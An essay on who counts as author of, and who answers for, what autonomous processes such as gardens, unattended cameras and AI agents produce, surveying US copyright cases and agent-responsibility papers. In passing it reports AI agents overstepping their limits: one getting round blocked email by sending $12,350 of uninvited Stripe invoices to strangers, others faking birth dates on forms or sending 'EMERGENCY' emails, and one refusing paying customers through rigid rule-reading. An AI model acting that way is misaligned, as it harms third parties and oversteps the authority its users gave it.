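# Authorship and Responsibility for What a Process Produces When People Start It but Do Not Direct It

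## What it means to start a process without directing it

In law and ethics, attribution means assigning a result to a person as its author, as the one whose act it was, or as the one who must answer for it. This is easy when one person chose every part of the result, as with a handwritten letter. It is harder when a person starts something and lets it determine the details, as do gardeners, dog owners, composers who roll dice for their notes, and banks that run trading software. The general term is autonomous process, which means anything that, once started, determines features of its result that no person chose.

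The problem is much older than computers, and courts have faced it in copyright disputes over a planted garden and over photographs a monkey took. AI agents have made it more pressing. These are systems built around a language model that can send emails, spend money and run code as well as answer questions. A long-running agent pursues a goal for hours, days or weeks and chooses its own steps. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegating to such a system as transferring authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf. It warns that an agent can pass its evaluations and still fail the user, often in ways the user will not notice.

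### Configuring and directing

People configure a process when they choose its goal, rules, materials, limits or permissions before it runs. They direct it when they choose or approve particular steps, or particular features of the result, while it runs.

A gardener configures when she chooses the bed, the seed and the spacing. Rain, soil and slugs determine most of the rest. If she comes back in June to cut a branch or move a plant, she is directing. A dog owner configures by training the dog, choosing the park and unclipping the lead. After that he can direct the dog only with his voice, and only if it listens. Configuring a trading program is far more exact. A firm might write a rule to buy a share whenever its price falls three per cent below its weekly average, up to a fixed total. The program then places thousands of orders. Nobody chose any of them, although the rule and the market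 data together determine every one. A trader who cancels a single order is directing.

An AI agent takes its instructions in ordinary language, which leaves gaps that the agent fills. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines where these gaps lie, drawing on twelve open-source code repositories for personal AI agents and interviews with ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions. Typically, a timer in the code wakes the model while the user is away, and the model then decides whether to write a note, revise what it has stored about the user, or send a message. The interviewees had set up these timers and understood them, but still felt that the agent was making its own choices, which the paper summarizes as "the wake-up was theirs, the choice was the agent's." This feeling doesn't show that the builder is less responsible, but it does match the engineering,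 because the person who configures the agent gives it an occasion to act and leaves open what it will do.

People decide how much of a process to leave open. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator has a lot of autonomy and hardly any agency. Most worries about long-running agents concern systems with a lot of both.

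The line between configuring and directing is blurry. Someone who rewrites an agent's instructions every morning is nominally configuring it but comes close to directing it.

### Four questions in one

"Who is responsible?" sounds like a single question, but it runs together four, and the answers can name different people.

Authorship is the status of being the maker of a work, which carries credit and sometimes legal rights. If a company director signs and publishes an apology that a ghostwriter drafted, the director is apologising even though the ghostwriter made the text.

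When a shop assistant agrees to sell a coat at half price, the sale counts as the shop's act. The owner normally has to honour it, even if she was asleep at the time and nobody could blame her.

Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame. A driver who texts while driving past a school and by luck hits no one deserves blame but owes nobody compensation.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or to bear a penalty, and it can exist without blame. A courier firm will usually have to compensate a cyclist whom its driver carelessly knocks down while making deliveries, even if the firm chose and trained him with every care. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, which means liability for a wrong that another person committed.

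The contracts that now govern AI agents tend to answer several of these questions with a single rule. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined terms of service and found that they treat whatever the agent does as an extension of the user's intent. The user owns the output and is responsible for it, however much of the work the agent did unprompted. This rule is simple and suits the companies that write the terms, but it is a poor guide to the other questions. A stranger whom the agent harms never agreed to those terms, and owning code does not show that the user was careless with it. The paper proposes recording responsibility separately for starting an action, approving a plan, executing a change and deploying it.

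### Causing, controlling, foreseeing, intending

Four further ideas appear in nearly every answer. Suppose a man lets his dog off the lead in a park. The dog runs across a path, and a cyclist swerves, falls and breaks her wrist.

To decide whether he caused the injury, Anglo-American courts usually start with the "but-for" test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it, the defendant's action is a cause if the victim would not have suffered the harm without it. The cyclist would not have fallen if he had kept the dog on its lead, so he is a cause, but so are the dog's breeder and the friend who invited her out that day. Courts therefore narrow the list with a second requirement, proximate cause, which has no precise definition. Judges say that the cause must not be too remote, or the way it led to the harm too freakish, or the harm unforeseeable, and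 their decisions show that these formulas are not equivalent.

A later person can also break the chain. If a stranger grabs the dog and sets it on the cyclist, the owner may no longer be responsible for what the dog does. According to the encyclopedia, the newcomer must act after the defendant, voluntarily and without coercion, from a motive the defendant did not supply, and with serious fault, usually on purpose. The newcomer must also be a responsible agent, which rules out a small child. An AI agent fits these conditions badly. Read literally, the doctrine concerns human beings, so an AI agent's choice could not break the chain in this way, though a freak event still might. I would not rely heavily on the literal reading, because the judges who shaped the doctrine had only people to consider.

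The dog's owner controlled whether the dog ran loose and where, but had little control over its path once it was running. People who only configure a process are generally in the same position. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) bases responsibility on who makes the choice. Under its "Downstream Principle", whoever receives a request has the power to choose, much as the catcher, not the thrower, decides whether to catch a ball. An agent that can refuse an instruction is therefore responsible for acting on it. Burgess also gives the agent's owner "ultimate responsibility" for the agent. The two claims can be consistent because they can answer different questions, the first about whose choice it was and the second about who must answer for it to everyone else.

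People also seem, at least sometimes, to hold the party who carries out an act more responsible than the party who started it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged a hacking incident where one party gave instructions and the other carried them out. The human and the AI swapped roles between conditions. In the conditions labelled medium agency, participants assigned more causality, blame and foreseeability to whoever did the hacking, whether human or AI. Reactions to a short story do not settle what the law ought to be, but they do suggest that many people will see "she only gave the instruction" as a partial excuse.

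Foreseeability concerns what a reasonable person in the man's place could have expected. It is generally enough that such a person could have expected this kind of harm, even if the man never pictured this cyclist or her injured wrist. If the dog has chased bicycles before, the harm was plainly foreseeable. Negligence, the failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, depends largely on foreseeability. Someone who sets an AI agent running for a month can be nearly certain that it will do something surprising but have no idea what. It is disputable whether that counts as having foreseen the particular surprise.

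To intend a result is to aim at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A man who lets his dog loose so it can run does not intend anyone to fall, even if he knows someone might. The difference matters in law, where under a common-law maxim no harm is too remote if it was intended. A person who starts an autonomous process can intend its outcome without intending any of the steps. Blame normally requires some mixture of control, foresight and intention. Some philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a process causes harm for which blame seems due but no one meets these conditions.

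### The printmaker

A printmaker gives an AI agent $2,000, an email account, a web shop and instructions to sell her prints for 30 days. She does not check on it during that time. The agent designs a poster, buys advertising at ten times the usual price, and publishes a false accusation against a rival.

The printmaker is a hypothetical example. In the usual vocabulary she is the deployer, who puts the system to use, gives it its task and grants its permissions. The developer is whoever built the model or system. For the poster, the question is who made it. For the advertising, the question is whose purchase it was, and so whether she has to pay for it. For the accusation, the main questions are who is to blame and who must compensate the rival.

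People have already tried set-ups similar to hers. Anthropic had an instance of its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small office shop, with a web search tool and a simulated email tool. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the experiment grew within about a year into AI-run stores and cafes.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gives the closest example of what goes wrong. Each of seven agents got $300, an unlocked computer, an email address, a payments account, 72 hours and the prompt "Make as much money as you can, starting now." One agent, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, set up a service that audited public code. When its email providers began to block it, it noticed that the payments company Stripe automatically emails invoices to customers. It sent 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each and $12,350 in total, to strangers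 who had ordered nothing. In its recorded reasoning, it considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and concluded that this was "a legitimate sales action". The staff stepped in after recipients complained about spam, and voided every invoice. Nobody at the company had chosen to bill strangers, though somebody had chosen to give the agent a payments account and an open-ended goal.

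A later trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, produced milder versions of the printmaker's troubles. AI models thought up businesses and ran them in the real world. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each of the 15 businesses had $1,000 and no human help, and every one lost money. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but advertised so heavily that it lost $203 per business on average. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do. Both trials lasted about three days, a tenth of the time the printmaker stays away.

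### Four levels of direction

The right judgment in the printmaker's case may depend on how closely she directed the agent. We can examine this by varying her role while keeping the poster, the advertising and the accusation the same.

1. *She approves every step.* The agent proposes each design, purchase and post, and nothing happens until she says yes.
2. *She approves a plan.* The agent drafts a plan for the month, she amends and accepts it, and the agent then settles wording, prices and timing.
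3. *She sets a goal and limits.* She tells the agent to sell the prints within 30 days and $2,000, and the agent makes the plan as well. This is the case as first told.
4. *She sets a standing purpose.* She tells the agent to look after her print business, with no particular task. The agent picks its own tasks and starts other agents to do them.

The method comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, where Feng and colleagues replay one research request with the same model and tools, changing only the user's role. At their lowest level, the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At a higher level, the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and takes over some of the tasks. Higher still, the agent leads, and the user can comment or pause it but cannot take over. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to a ten-level one that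 Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines by remote control. The levels of driving automation are a related scale. The labels can mislead. In the scales that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects, "consultant" means the AI in one and the user in another. The "approver" in the five-level scale of *Levels of Autonomy* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs approval for something risky, which is a far lighter role than the printmaker's at level 1.

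Level 1 looks like full direction, but it may not be when the reviewer is busy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its settings indicate. The paper suggests measuring how long reviewers take to approve proposals and how often they edit or reject them, and including proposals with deliberate mistakes to see who catches them. If the printmaker clicked yes to the accusation two seconds after it appeared, she approved it but could hardly be said to have chosen it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out longer and more complex chains of them, and recommends human decisions at chosen points, according to how risky and how reversible the action is.

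The difficulty at level 2 is that plans lack detail. "Explain why our prints are better than the competition's" is a sensible line in a marketing plan. An agent could carry it out with a truthful comparison, but it might think a false accusation would also count.

Limits at level 3 differ greatly in strength. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng and colleagues found that whether a limit holds depends on whether code or a prompt enforces it. An agent whose account contains $2,000 and offers no credit cannot spend more, but an instruction to be fair to rivals works only as well as the agent reads and follows it. Agents can also apply a limit too strictly. Faisal reports that in the Andon Labs trial, GPT-6.2 Astra took a rule about delivery within 24 hours so literally that it turned away paying customers.

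The printmaker could also mix the levels. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task and tool, requiring approval before some actions, review after others, and an automatic halt when certain warning signs appear. Willison (2026), writing about an agent that sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its own mistaken orders, argued that people running such experiments should stay in the loop for any outbound action that affects others. If the printmaker had followed that advice, she would have seen the accusation before her rival did, and could still have left the poster entirely to the agent. Users seem to make similar distinctions. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI should do, how involved people should stay, how far the AI should lead, and who should make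 the consequential decisions. A single level number combines all of these judgments, which is a reason to treat the four levels as reference points.

Level 4 already has real examples. According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and handed it to an agent, Luna, to "do whatever it wanted with it". Luna designed the shop and advertised for human staff. Once agents start other agents, it becomes hard to establish even what happened. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service. The log records the second agent's call but not that the first agent began the task. In the printmaker's case, a log like that would identify the agent that posted the accusation but not the one that had set it to work.

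## Authorship by control over the form of the work

A perfect log of the printmaker's agent would show which program drew the poster, but not whether the poster has an author. American copyright law starts from the principle that the author of a work is whoever determines its form, which lawyers call "expression" and contrast with the idea. For example, a lighthouse in a storm is an idea that anyone may paint, but the particular waves, clouds and brushstrokes on a canvas are expression, and the painter is their author.

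Someone who supplies only the idea is therefore not an author. If describing a lighthouse were enough, whoever described it first would have a claim on every picture that fitted the description. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), an official account of how the principle applies to AI, includes a version of this worry from the Kernochan Center at Columbia Law School. One typed instruction can yield endless different pictures. A right over all of them would come close to a right over a method of making pictures, which the copyright statute rules out. Courts often defer to the judgment of the Office, which examines applications to register copyrights and advises Congress, but they can overrule it.

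### A photograph and a sculpture

The US Supreme Court decided *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* in 1884. A lithographic company had copied Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde, and it argued that a photograph has no author because a machine makes it. The Court defined an author as the one "to whom anything owes its origin" and considered what Sarony had contributed to the picture. He had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression on Wilde's face. Those choices gave the picture its look, so Sarony was its author. Using a camera did not disqualify him, but it would not have been enough to make him an author, since the Court thought some photographs might be mere mechanical reproductions.

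Later judges readily recognized photographers as authors. *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a 1921 opinion in which Learned Hand wrote that even a simple photograph shows the personal influence of its author. But photographers get rights only over what they contributed, which may be how a scene looks through the lens and nothing in the scene itself. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), a federal appeals court held that a photographer's copyright in a picture of a father carrying his daughter piggyback near a church did not cover the pose, the clothes, or the church against a bright blue sky.

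In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), the Supreme Court held that, as a general rule, the author is the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". A nonprofit had conceived of a sculpture and commissioned an artist, James Earl Reid, to make it, and both later claimed to be the author. Reid met the Court's definition because he had sketched the design and carried it out. The main exception is for employees, whose employers the law treats as authors, but the Court held that Reid was not an employee. The nonprofit might still have been a joint author. However, the Copyright Office reads an appeals court's opinion in the same case as saying that a party who gives only suggestions and directions, however detailed, is not a joint author.

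Authors do not have to do the physical work. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man had assembled a set of maps and told a printing firm in specific detail how to combine them. The printers changed the scales and relettered the street names, but the court accepted that he could still be the author because they had not altered the substance of what he expressed. It added that work done for an author in this way must be "rote or mechanical". In two other cases, courts held that the person giving instructions was not an author, because the people carrying them out still had most of the form to work out. In one, a woman whose employer had commissioned some software told the programmers what tasks it should perform and how it should sort data. In the other, a builder gave a drafting firm a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. A good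 way to apply the principle is therefore to ask how much of the form is still open when the person stops giving instructions.

### A garden, a monkey and a machine

In the cases about software and floor plans, other people worked out the rest of the form, and they could be authors of what they made. If an autonomous process works out the rest, there may be no author.

Chapman Kelley, an artist, planted a large wildflower garden in a Chicago park and sued after the park authority cut it back. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the garden had no copyright. The court reasoned that authors must be human and that works "owing their form to the forces of nature" do not qualify. It also thought a living garden changes too much to count as fixed, which copyright separately requires.

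The ruling is easy to accept for the flowers, whose colours and heights depended on seed, soil and weather, but harder to accept for the layout. Kelley planted the garden in large ovals, so he determined the outline of the beds, just as a photographer who arranges a drape determines its folds. If the court had examined the garden feature by feature, as courts do with photographs, it might have credited Kelley with the plan of the beds and nature with the rest. He would still have had to show that the garden was fixed.

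*Naruto v. Slater* began when a macaque pressed the shutter of a camera belonging to the wildlife photographer David Slater. An animal rights organisation sued Slater on the monkey's behalf, and two courts rejected the claim on different grounds. In 2016, the trial court held that a monkey is not an "author" under the Copyright Act. In 2018, the appeals court ruled on standing, the right to bring a claim. It held that the Act does not allow animals to sue, partly because its provisions about marriage and inheritance imply human beings. The U.S. Copyright Office conflates the two rulings in the main text of its report but distinguishes them in a footnote.

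Neither court decided whether Slater himself was the author. Under the control principle, that would depend on what he did beforehand. He would have a good claim to be the author of the pictures' look if he had set the angle, the lens and the exposure and left only the shutter to the monkeys, but very little claim if a monkey carried the camera off and pointed it at its own face.

Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author and himself as its owner. On the form he wrote that the machine had created the picture autonomously. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register it. The court pointed to rules in the statute that make sense only for people, such as a copyright term that runs for the author's life plus 70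 years.

Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025) explains that the court did not consider this argument because he had waived it before the Copyright Office. The court also did not decide how much AI an author may use. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place but was not a judgment on the merits.

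Of these three claims, only Kelley's required a court to decide whether the person who had started the process was the author.

### Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen says that he, not the software, is the author of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he made in 2022 with the AI image generator Midjourney. It won a state art competition. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its main brief in the lawsuit that followed, describes how he made it. He entered prompts, the written descriptions that Midjourney turns into pictures, at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney produced a grid of four candidates. He used a "variations" feature to get four more images similar in style and composition to one he had chosen, and eventually accepted one. Then he enlarged it, retouched it in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with a second AI program.

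Allen applied for registration that September, naming himself as sole author and not mentioning AI. The Office learned about the AI through national press coverage of the image and asked for his prompts. He refused, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick, but listed the kinds of things the prompts covered, such as subject, genre, tone, colours, composition, and how lifelike the image should be. The Office was willing to consider registering what he had added himself if he disclaimed the image Midjourney generated. Allen declined, lost two requests for reconsideration, and sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024.

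In his motion of August 2025, Allen relies heavily on photography and calls the camera "another revolutionary creative tool". He argues roughly that Sarony used a machine and was still an author, because he made creative choices about what it produced. Since then, the Supreme Court has held in *Feist*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory, that a work needs only a very small amount of creativity. Allen adds that photographers benefit from luck all the time, and that no court has ever denied one a copyright for lacking "sufficient control" over specific results. He concludes that it would be arbitrary to demand such control from someone who uses Midjourney. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports that he also accuses the Office in the motion of trying to "police a creator's methods". Allen also argues that an artist can adopt an accident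 as his own, which is a different theory of authorship and has to be judged separately.

The U.S. Copyright Office replied on 16 January 2026. It agrees that an author may use a machine and need not physically make the work. It says it never found the image insufficiently creative, but objects that most of the creativity visible in it is not Allen's. Sarony arranged the drapes himself, whereas Allen described what he wanted and Midjourney produced a version of it. The Office compares Allen to a collector who gives a painter general directions, looks at several attempts and accepts one. It adds that the number of prompts doesn't matter, because copyright does not reward effort. *Feist* rejected the idea that it does, known as the "sweat of the brow" doctrine.

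As evidence, the Office cites Midjourney's documentation and examples of the program's output. According to the documentation, the program randomises whatever a prompt leaves out, and a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eyes. A prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several bunnies with high ears, one with an ear missing, and at least one that looked unhappy.

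These examples are good evidence about Midjourney in 2022, but they concern other people's prompts. Allen kept his final prompt secret, so nobody at the Office could compare it with his image. This mainly hurts his own case, since a claim to have controlled the image is hard to assess without the words that supposedly controlled it. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* summarises a more specific account from his court papers, in which women in Victorian dresses and space helmets perform opera on a stage, before an audience and a window onto the outer world. Allen may well deserve credit for this distinctive idea. But a hundred painters could follow his description and produce a hundred different pictures, so under *Reid* the description looks much more like the commission than the sculpture.

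In a comment to the Office, the copyright scholars Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a person who instructs an AI in enough detail that the output reflects her original conception should count as its author. In its 2025 report, the Office allows that a system might one day follow instructions so closely that its own contribution becomes rote or mechanical, so it disagrees with them mainly about whether any system has reached that point. Controlling a complicated picture through words is hard because a description leaves out most of what one can see in it. Words can completely determine a simple drawing, such as "a black circle, four centimetres across, in the exact centre of a white square", but that drawing probably has too little creativity to earn a copyright.

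The Beijing Internet Court also started from the premise that an author must be human, but in 2023 it reached a different result on similar facts. A man had made an image with the generator Stable Diffusion, using more than 150 prompts followed by adjustments, and the court held that he was its author because the image reflected his personal choices. Courts can therefore agree on this premise and still disagree about how much of the form a person has to determine.

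A footnote in the American brief may turn out to matter more than most of the main text. In it, the Office says the case does not concern newer models, released in early 2025, which offer some ability to edit images step by step in plain English. By contrast, it says, nothing in the record indicates that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th, and at each stage he could only take a whole image or reject it and try again.

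The last claim seems slightly too strong. By the Office's own account, Allen also used the variations feature, which kept the general style and composition of an image he liked and changed other things. His choices therefore carried over to some extent from one set of images to the next, but he could not choose what would change. A user of a step-by-step editor can ask for the singer on the left to step back and for her dress to be darker, while the rest of the picture stays much the same. After fifty such instructions, the user has done something quite like what Sarony did when he posed Wilde and arranged the drapes.

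Two features of the lawsuit will limit what it can settle. The court is reviewing an agency's decision, and the Office argues that the judge should consider only whether its refusal was reasonable on the record it had. The Office also says that if Allen wins, it should reconsider his application, so he might still not get a registration. The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's note *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no ruling appears to have followed.

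### Thrown paint and unattended cameras

Allen is right that artists often leave things to chance. Jackson Pollock dripped and flung paint without knowing where every drop would land. Wildlife photographers leave cameras unattended in the woods. People who commented on the Office's inquiry used both examples to argue that lack of control can't disqualify someone who writes prompts from authorship.

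The U.S. Copyright Office answered in its 2025 report that Pollock and the photographer both determine the form of their work in ways that a prompter does not. Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers, the depth of texture and the placement of each addition, and carried out these choices with his own body. The photographer chooses the angle, location, speed and exposure, and may edit the footage afterwards. On this view, authorship depends on how much a person controls the work rather than how well she can predict it.

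That last point is correct, but it is in tension with some of the Office's own evidence. Both the report and the brief stress that the same prompt gives different pictures each time. But the report also explains that Midjourney users can set a "seed", the number from which the program generates the random noise it starts from. With the same seed and the same prompt, a user gets nearly the same picture every time. Setting the seed removes almost all the chance without giving the user any more control over what the owl looks like. Pollock controlled the form of his paintings, though he could not have repeated one drop for drop. The amount of randomness is therefore at most a clue to how much control a person has over a work's form.

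A better account of the difference is that a person controls a feature only if she can change it by choosing differently and knows roughly what the change will do. Pollock could put more black in the lower left corner by moving his arm there. The photographer can move her tripod a metre to the left and know how the trees will shift in the frame. She may never have noticed half of those trees, but her choice of angle determines where each of them appears. Someone who types "birch wood at dawn" ensures that the picture will contain birches but leaves their positions open. If she changes a word, the whole picture may change, but she can't predict how. Her words are a but-for cause of the picture's details, but they don't give her control over them.

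On this account, the Office's distinction holds for Midjourney as Allen used it. The distinction also implies, though the report does not spell this out, that a person can be an author without directing anything while the process runs, provided that the configuration fixes particular features of the result. Apart from any editing, the photographer chose the angle, location, speed and exposure before she left. These choices configured the process, and the Office treats them as authorship.

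The photographer can still have a claim to a picture that her camera takes after a month unattended in the woods. Suppose she straps the camera to a tree, sets the focus and exposure, and has a motion sensor fire the shutter. On day 30 a fox walks past and the camera takes a superb picture. She chose the angle and the framing, so she has a claim to them. The fox, its posture and the fresh snow are not hers, for the same reason that the church in *Harney* was not the photographer's. Her claim to the moment is weaker than if she had pressed the shutter herself, because she chose only the rule that the camera should fire when something moves. So the picture probably passes, but she is the author of rather little of it, and another photographer could take a similar picture of the same fox.

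Time matters indirectly, because the longer the camera hangs there, the more likely it is that her settings stop determining the picture. If a deer knocks it sideways in the second week and the best photograph comes in the third, the deer determined the framing. She gives up control deliberately if she installs a camera that follows animals, zooms in on them and sets its own exposure. Software then determines nearly everything on which the Office bases the photographer's authorship, and her position is close to Allen's. She might still pick the best of ten thousand frames, but selecting a picture is a different basis for authorship from controlling its form.

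No fixed amount of chance rules out authorship. At one extreme, the International Trademark Association gave the Office the example of a program that fills each pixel with a randomly selected colour, and thought it obvious that the result would not be a work of authorship. Many cases fall between that program and Pollock. Someone might hang a leaking paint can on a string and swing it over a canvas. She chooses the colour, the length of the string and the push, and she knows that a harder push gives wider curves. She is plausibly the author of the pattern, though not of the spatters. If she instead leaves open cans on a roof and a storm tips them over a canvas, she has controlled the colours and little else. Chance seems to be too much once it determines the features that give the work its character, but people will disagree about which features those are. The Office accepts that it can offer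 few bright-line rules and that each work needs its own judgment.

Ordinary snapshots raise the hardest objection to the control principle. A tourist taps her phone's screen without thinking, and the software picks the focus and exposure. If Learned Hand was right, she is an author. Allen worked through hundreds of prompts and, on the Office's view, is not the author of the picture that Midjourney produced. This looks unfair, and the only reply available under the control principle is that authorship never depended on thought or effort. The tourist fixed exactly what would be in the frame and from where when she pointed the phone, while Allen fixed nothing so definite. That reply is consistent, but anyone who values authorship as credit for creative work could reasonably find it unsatisfying, and might prefer to conclude that the tourist deserves less than the law gives her.

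### The printmaker's poster

In the printmaker's case as first told, she gives her agent a goal, a budget and 30 days, and the agent designs a poster while she is away. She did not ask for a poster or choose its colours, wording or layout. By the control principle she isn't its author, and the agent can't be one in law, so the poster has no author. The terms of service may well say that she owns whatever the agent makes, but a contract can transfer only rights that exist. If the poster has no copyright, a rival can copy it without infringing.

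Part of the poster may still be the printmaker's, since an advertisement for her prints probably shows one. The U.S. Copyright Office registered a comparable work in 2023, when the artist Kris Kashtanova fed a hand-drawn illustration of a masked face with roses into an AI system and asked for a photorealistic version. The outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems and leaves were clearly visible in the result. The registration covered those features but not the realistic lips and the lighting that the system had added. The Office refused another applicant, who had an AI program redo his photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, partly because the output did not clearly show the photograph. So the printmaker remains the author of any print of hers that the agent reproduces on the poster, but she has no such claim if it only imitates her style.

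Closer supervision adds little to her claim to authorship. At level 2 she amends and accepts a plan, which might say "a cheerful poster in blue, showing our best seller". That is an idea, much like the list of tasks that the woman gave the programmers. At level 1 she approves the finished design before the agent posts it. This counts as directing and may matter a great deal in deciding who must answer for a false accusation, but it does not make her an author. The builder who supplied a sketch of a floor plan also approved the final drawings, and the court held that he was not an author of them.

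To become the author, she would have to determine the form herself. She could send the agent a full layout and have it only set the type and export the file, which would be rote work like that of the printers in *Andrien*. She could also rework the agent's draft, and would then be the author of her changes if they were creative enough. Or she could use the kind of step-by-step editor that the Office's footnote leaves aside, and tell it to move the heading, crop the image and warm the background until she had decided almost everything on the page. No American court appears to have decided whether that would be enough. If an agent with access to the same editor made all those changes itself while she was away, the use of the editor would not strengthen her claim to authorship.

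## Authorship by choosing the result or arranging for its creation

When the printmaker comes back after 30 days, she may like the agent's poster enough to put her name on it. She did not determine its form, so she needs some other reason to call it hers. She could point out that she chose to keep it, combined it with other material, arranged for it to exist, or owns the machine that made it. People have made all of these claims in court or to government offices. Accepting each claim would reward something different, and each is complicated by the fact that one person can now generate a million pictures with very little effort.

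### Adopting an accident

Adoption means accepting as one's own a result that one did not shape. The authority usually cited for it is a remark by the American appeals judge Jerome Frank (1951), in *Alfred Bell & Co. Ltd. v. Catalda Fine Arts, Inc.* Alfred Bell held copyrights in mezzotints, a kind of engraving, that reproduced old paintings. Catalda copied the mezzotints and argued that nobody could have a copyright in a reproduction of something already free to copy. Frank answered that an author need only add more than a "merely trivial" variation, and that these engravers had. He added that the copyrights would be valid even if the differences from the paintings had been accidental. A copyist might produce something new because of bad eyesight or "a shock caused by a clap of thunder", and he "may adopt it as his and copyright it".

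Allen relies on this passage in his lawsuit over the Midjourney image. The U.S. Copyright Office replies in its brief that he misreads it. A later court called the remark dictum, meaning that the decision did not depend on it, and there was evidence that the engravers never meant to imitate the paintings exactly. The Office also says that Frank meant variations that came from the engraver himself. On this reading, a person's own expression can be original even if he didn't intend it, but accepting someone else's expression doesn't make him its author. Allen concedes that picking out a shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

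The Office is probably right about the case, but it doesn't explain why it should matter whose hand slipped. An engraver has no more control over a thunderclap than Allen had over Midjourney. A better explanation is that the engraver cut the rest of the plate. He can leave the slip, scrape it out or work it into a shadow, and whatever he does has to fit the lines around it. When he adopts the slip, he claims a small part of a work he otherwise shaped himself, whereas Allen would have to claim most of the picture by adopting it.

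The copyright scholars Ginsburg and Budiardjo (2019) reject adoption as a complete substitute for taking part in a work's creation. Their objection, which the U.S. Copyright Office quotes in its 2025 report, is that the law would name the wrong author and in effect give adopters rights in ideas. The law professor Daniel Gervais made a similar point to the Office. If he goes to a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset, with trees in the distance, finding one that fits his idea does not make him its author.

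The gallery example is slightly unfair to Allen, because someone else painted the elephant and deserves the credit. When a program makes the picture, no other human author is denied credit. But the objection about ideas still applies, since the visitor contributes only a wish and the recognition that a picture satisfies it.

One group of publishers told the Copyright Office that a user who keeps prompting until she gets what she wants is like a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas. The Authors Guild compared her to someone spinning a roulette wheel. The Office sided with the Guild, reasoning that revising a prompt only re-rolls the dice. Each dab of paint adds to the ones already on the canvas, so the publishers' comparison fits only to the extent that a user's choices carry over from one image to the next, as some of Allen's did.

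A single choice can determine very little about a picture, even when there are a million to choose from. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item from a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so someone who generates a million pictures and keeps one has answered the equivalent of at most 20 such questions about it. Describing a detailed picture would take many thousands. If she instead picks one picture out of four, has the program vary it, and repeats this for 100 rounds, she can answer up to 200 questions, two per round, and each choice builds on the last, as a dog breeder's choices do. These numbers measure how much a choice determines, not how good it is.

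Recognizing adoption as authorship rewards taste, which is a real skill. But if acceptance were enough, someone could accept a million pictures with one click, and the law would not be rewarding taste. The harm would be limited because, as Frank explained, copyright does not stop a stranger from independently producing the same work. Still, the mass adopter could accuse people of copying any of her million pictures.

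### Choosing and arranging many outputs

Kris Kashtanova, the artist who later registered the masked face with roses, wrote the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and used Midjourney to generate its images. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the book before it knew about Midjourney, then reopened the matter when it found out. Kashtanova described a process of trial and error involving "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". In February 2023, the Office decided that Kashtanova was not the author of the images but was the author of the text, and of the way the images were selected and arranged with the text on each page. It issued a new registration limited to those contributions. The Office says it also accepted that edits to individual images could count as human authorship.

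Choosing and placing a few dozen pictures makes someone an author, while choosing one picture does not, because an arrangement has a form of its own. Kashtanova decided the order of the pictures and which words went with each. They could have swapped two panels and known exactly what would change. They had ordinary control over the form of the page, though not over the form of the pictures.

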